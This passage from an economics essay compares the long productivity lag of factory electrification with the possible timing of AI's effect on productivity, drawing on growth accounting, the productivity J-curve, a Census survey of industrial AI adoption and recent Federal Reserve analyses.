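Both can be right because they measured different things. A workshop with one small motor and no steam engine is fully electric, but it uses very little electricity. The followers switched to electricity quickly but remained much less mechanised. If productivity depends on how much powered equipment each worker has, the electric share overstates their progress.

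Germany is the hardest case for the theory. Its factories were electrifying too, but labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year in 1925–1938, barely more than the 2.7 percent in 1902–1913. Ristuccia and Solomou blame the war, hyperinflation, the depression and a heavily regulated economy. They conclude that electrification was "possibly a necessary condition" for faster growth but not a sufficient one. That is reasonable, but comparing only four countries is not a demanding test, especially when Germany needs a separate explanation.

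### How does electricity compare with steam and computers?

Crafts compared the three technologies by adding up the growth that came from investment in the new equipment, rising productivity in the industries that supplied it and, for electricity, spillovers to its users. The table gives the results in percentage points of annual economic growth.

| Technology | Period | Contribution |
|---|---|---:|
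| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1860 | 0.26 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

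The 0.98-point figure for electricity in the 1920s is not independent support for David, because about 0.7 points of it is the spillover from David and Wright's regression, scaled down to manufacturing's share of the economy. Without the spillover, electricity's contribution would be about 0.3 points. Crafts and two coauthors later estimated a smaller spillover of 0.16 points, which would make the total a little over 0.4.

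Steam had an even longer delay than electricity. James Watt invented his improved engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to British growth until the railways spread after 1830. Crafts argues that new technologies start slowly because the new equipment is at first a tiny part of a country's capital, so even large gains for its users barely affect the total. This would be true even if nobody had to rebuild a factory. This reasoning also led him to think that the productivity paradox came mostly from inflated expectations, since computers before 1995 had contributed about as much as electricity did in a comparable early phase.

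David's explanation of the delay has therefore held up better than his estimate of the resulting gain. Electricity could not have raised national productivity much in 1900, and both the American industry data and the British record link later gains to its spread. But his estimate that motors explained half of the acceleration now looks high, and neither his regression nor the later one can separate unit drive from other uses of motors. The 1920s surge also depended on expensive labour, better-educated workers and new methods in the car and chemical industries, all of which coincided with cheap power.

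## Does the electrification lag tell us how long AI will take?

We cannot use the history of electrification to predict when AI will raise productivity, because the electrification lag was anywhere from 5 to 40 years, depending on when one starts counting. Most people who compare the two technologies instead use the history to argue that firms must reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and that reorganising takes longer than inventing. They disagree about how much longer, and how large the gain will eventually be.

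### Who makes the comparison?

James Pethokoukis retold David's argument in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023), an essay prompted by David's death and published two months after ChatGPT came out. He warned that the learning and investment AI required might even lower productivity growth at first. Niall Kishtainy, writing for the IMF (2025), draws a similar lesson from the time it took steam to move workers into factories, electricity to change production lines and computers to change office administration. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economist Brad DeLong uses David's study to argue that the gains from such technologies are real but uneven across industries and slow to appear in official statistics.

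The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish four steps: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, individuals deciding to use them, and wider changes in organisations and laws. Each step has its own speed limit, so a better model does not by itself speed up the later ones. They also call electricity a "normal" technology, so the label does not mean they expect small effects.

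Their position has not softened as AI has improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep rising quickly but still think human and organisational change will set the pace. However, they think people can change the obstacles. If AI finds new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years, people can look for ways to speed up the trials. On this view, the lag depends partly on policy, much as David thought the computer's path did.

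People who expect a lag can still expect a great deal from AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think AI will affect growth with "long and variable lags", and they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. But they consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, and say this would already be massive.

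How long the gains would last is a separate question. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb with the dynamo. The bulb raised productivity as people bought it, but growth faded once everyone had one, whereas the dynamo kept prompting new inventions. If AI is more like the light bulb, it could spread quickly and still produce only a brief surge in productivity growth.

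### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm can lower its measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make 100 units a day. It moves 10 of them to reorganising the firm around AI, which means cleaning up data, rewriting procedures and training colleagues. The other 90 still make 9,000 units a day, but the firm employs 100 people, so output per worker falls by 10 percent, from 100 to 90. Later the 10 return to production, and each worker now makes 115 units a day. Output per worker is then 28 percent above its low point but only 15 percent above its original level.

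If the reorganisation was worth what it cost, the firm never became less productive. It made 9,000 units and a better way of working worth another 1,000 units, but the statistics counted only the 9,000. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named this pattern after the shape of its graph. Official figures understate productivity growth while firms are building these uncounted assets, and overstate it later, when the assets produce output that no recorded investment explains.

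They applied this to computer hardware and software, and found that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official level. In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. These figures imply that official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. That is small compared with the slowdown after 2004, and the statistics had also understated growth before then. The 2018 version found that AI's effect on measured productivity was still small but growing.

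The theory is hard to test while a technology is young. We would expect productivity to dip if firms were making investments that will pay off later, but also if they were wasting their money. The dip also has no fixed length. For software, the gap between true and official productivity was still widening in 2017, decades after most offices had bought computers.

### What happened in factories that adopted AI?

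The best evidence of a dip comes from American manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory survey of factories for 2021. The survey asked whether each plant used AI for six purposes, such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether it used particular technologies, such as machine vision. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 percent of the roughly 28,500 plants covered used any AI, and that few used it intensively.

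Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower TFP, with controls for many other differences between plants. The plants also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers in the short run. These are signs of real disruption, so the losses were not just the accounting effect in the example above.

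A second method, which relied on differences in whether a lack of AI skills had held plants back, gave an estimated loss of about 44 percent. This estimate applies only to plants that could easily have chosen either to use AI or not, and McElheran and colleagues do not treat it as typical. It is hard to believe even for those plants, because the same kind of method suggests that AI raised labour productivity by 40 percent at plants that did not use it but belonged to firms that did. Effects this large in opposite directions might mean that firms moved work between plants, or that the method was measuring the effect of something other than AI.

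The losses were concentrated in older plants. Younger plants that used one standard deviation more AI had about 2 percent higher labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. About half of the TFP loss at older plants came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as routines for tracking production problems. The gap between older and younger plants resembles the one between old and new cotton mills, though the cause there was that mill owners kept old equipment that still worked.

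The growth results include only businesses that survived. The researchers also do not know the year in which each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they cannot say when the losses turned into gains. Nearly all of this AI predated large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. An office worker's chatbot does not have to fit into a physical production line, as a system that predicts machine breakdowns does. The study is good evidence that AI can cause a J-curve, but it is weak evidence of how long one would last for today's systems.

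### Has AI raised productivity yet?

AI has probably not raised American productivity by much so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find small effects on national productivity and attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to factors that predate generative AI. Businesses are adopting the technology quickly, but most still use it lightly or not at all. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, estimates that about 18 percent of firms had adopted it by the end of 2025.

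In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, Pethokoukis (2026) accepts the Fed staff economists' conclusion but still expects the gains to come. He first applied the dynamo story to ChatGPT nearly four years earlier. The economists finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so they could easily have missed an effect that began that summer.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, doubts that productivity growth has picked up much. Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder rose by only 0.2 percent over the year. Because one figure covers a single quarter and the other a full year, the gap between them is weaker evidence against a pickup than it seems,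 and neither is much of a guide to 2026.

Companies are more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives reported gains and expected larger ones, but the gains the researchers could measure were smaller than those the executives perceived. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but that its effect remains unclear in national data.

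Executives may be overestimating what AI does for them, as the promoters of electric drive perhaps did in 1901. But Baslandze and colleagues also find that the gains come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Statistics often miss improvements in quality, as they did with electric light, so some of the gap between reported and measured gains could be real but uncounted output.

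The small share of work hours that AI assists can explain much of the puzzle without a J-curve or mismeasurement. Narayanan reported in slides for a World Bank talk on *AI as Normal Technology* that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. If AI raised output by 25 percent in those hours, output per hour across the economy would rise by 0.1 to 0.9 percent in total. That gain would be very hard to see if it were spread over a few years.

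Those figures are now old, and AI's effect could grow quickly. If the share of hours rose from 3.5 to 30 percent over five years, with the same 25 percent gain, AI would add about 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, nearly as much as growth rose during the computer boom.

### Why AI could be faster

A factory owner in 1900 who wanted the full benefit of electric motors had to tear out the shafts, rearrange the machines and often put up a new building. Most users of AI need only a computer and an internet connection, which they already have. AI does require new data centres, but its suppliers pay for them. Carollo and colleagues describe a construction boom so large that it has raised the price of memory chips.

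An AI company can also offer a new model to all its users on the day of release, and they can often switch to it without replacing any equipment. Electric utilities, by contrast, took until the 1910s to supply most of the motor capacity in American factories. If countries that electrified later could move faster because they adopted a mature technology, firms that already run on computers may have a similar advantage with AI.

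AI might also do some of the reorganising itself, which electric motors could not. AI systems can rewrite old software, document how an office works and help to train its staff. In the J-curve example, 10 of the 100 workers did this work. If AI reduced that group to 2, measured output per worker would fall by 2 percent instead of 10. Firms that had put off reorganising because of the cost would have less reason to wait. Outdated software and office routines may have held back the gains from computers, so AI's ability to help update them is a strong reason to expect a shorter lag.

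Demand for AI is also growing fast. Carollo and colleagues report that companies that make AI models have grown extremely quickly and now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Customers are unlikely to keep spending more on tools that don't help them.

### Why it could still be slow

AI sales measure how much customers buy, not how much more they produce per hour. Utilities' sales figures likewise could not have measured the benefits of factory electrification, which depended mostly on how owners rearranged the work.

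User numbers can also overstate how far AI has spread. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on a given day. They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think changing habits and organisations takes as long as ever.

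Their own example partly weakens their argument. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between models automatically, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. Low use had partly been a product design problem, which OpenAI fixed with a single release.

Other obstacles are harder for an AI company to remove. In 2024, about 12 percent of American doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Doctors are liable for malpractice and work under professional codes and rules for medical devices. A better model may deserve more trust, but it does not change who is responsible when a patient is harmed. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

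Speeding up one step also does little if another step is slower. Suppose a new drug takes two years to discover and eight to test. Even if AI made discovery instantaneous, the drug would still take eight years. In law, AI can speed up each side's work without resolving the dispute any sooner, because both sides can use it to produce more arguments and documents. AI may be cheap, but computers also became rapidly cheaper for two decades without lifting productivity growth.

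It is not clear how much of the reorganising AI can do. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Rewriting an old program is closer to the checkable kind, since programmers can compare the new version's results with the old one's. Deciding how a hospital should divide work between nurses, doctors and software is much more open-ended, and it may take months to find out whether a new arrangement works. AI will probably speed up the technical part of reorganisation well before it speeds up changes to people's jobs.

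Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, but they still expect outside obstacles to hold it back. Their argument is convincing for drug trials and air traffic control, where people must consent to the change, but less convincing for industries such as software, where a new firm could use AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals.

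### When does the clock start?

Even if AI followed the path of electricity exactly, the length of the delay would depend on which event in the history of electric power we compare with the arrival of modern AI. The table shows the number of years from three such events to 1922, near the start of the productivity surge, and adds each number to 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

| Starting point for electricity | Years to 1922 | Same delay from 2022 |
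|---|---:|---:|
| First central stations, 1882 | 40 | 2062 |
| Workable universal supply system, about 1902 | 20 | 2042 |
| Cheap utility power, 1914–1917 | 5–8 | 2027–2030 |

These dates are a test of the analogy, not a forecast. A productivity surge in 2028, 2042 or 2062 would match some version of the electrical record, so the record as a whole is almost no use for predicting when AI's surge will come.

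The other dates are just as open to choice. The deep-learning boom began in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Counting from 2012 moves the three results to 2052, 2032 and 2017–2020, and the last of these has already passed without a surge. The result also depends on the end point. Ristuccia and Solomou found that American productivity growth began to rise around 1906, only 24 years after the first central stations. Counting from 2022, the same lag would put AI's turning point in 2046.

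There is a good case for comparing 2022 with 1914–1917. By then electricity was cheap, and many factories could buy it without building a power plant. AI likewise reached people who already had computers and fast connections, at a price many of them could easily afford.

By 1914 manufacturers had three decades of experience with electric motors and could copy existing factories built around electric power. In 2022 almost nobody had organised a business around a large language model. Access to AI was about as easy as access to electricity in 1917, but knowledge of how to use it was closer to that of electricity in 1882. Manufacturers never had such easy access to electricity while knowing so little about how to use it, so we can't infer from electrification how quickly firms learn when easy access comes first.
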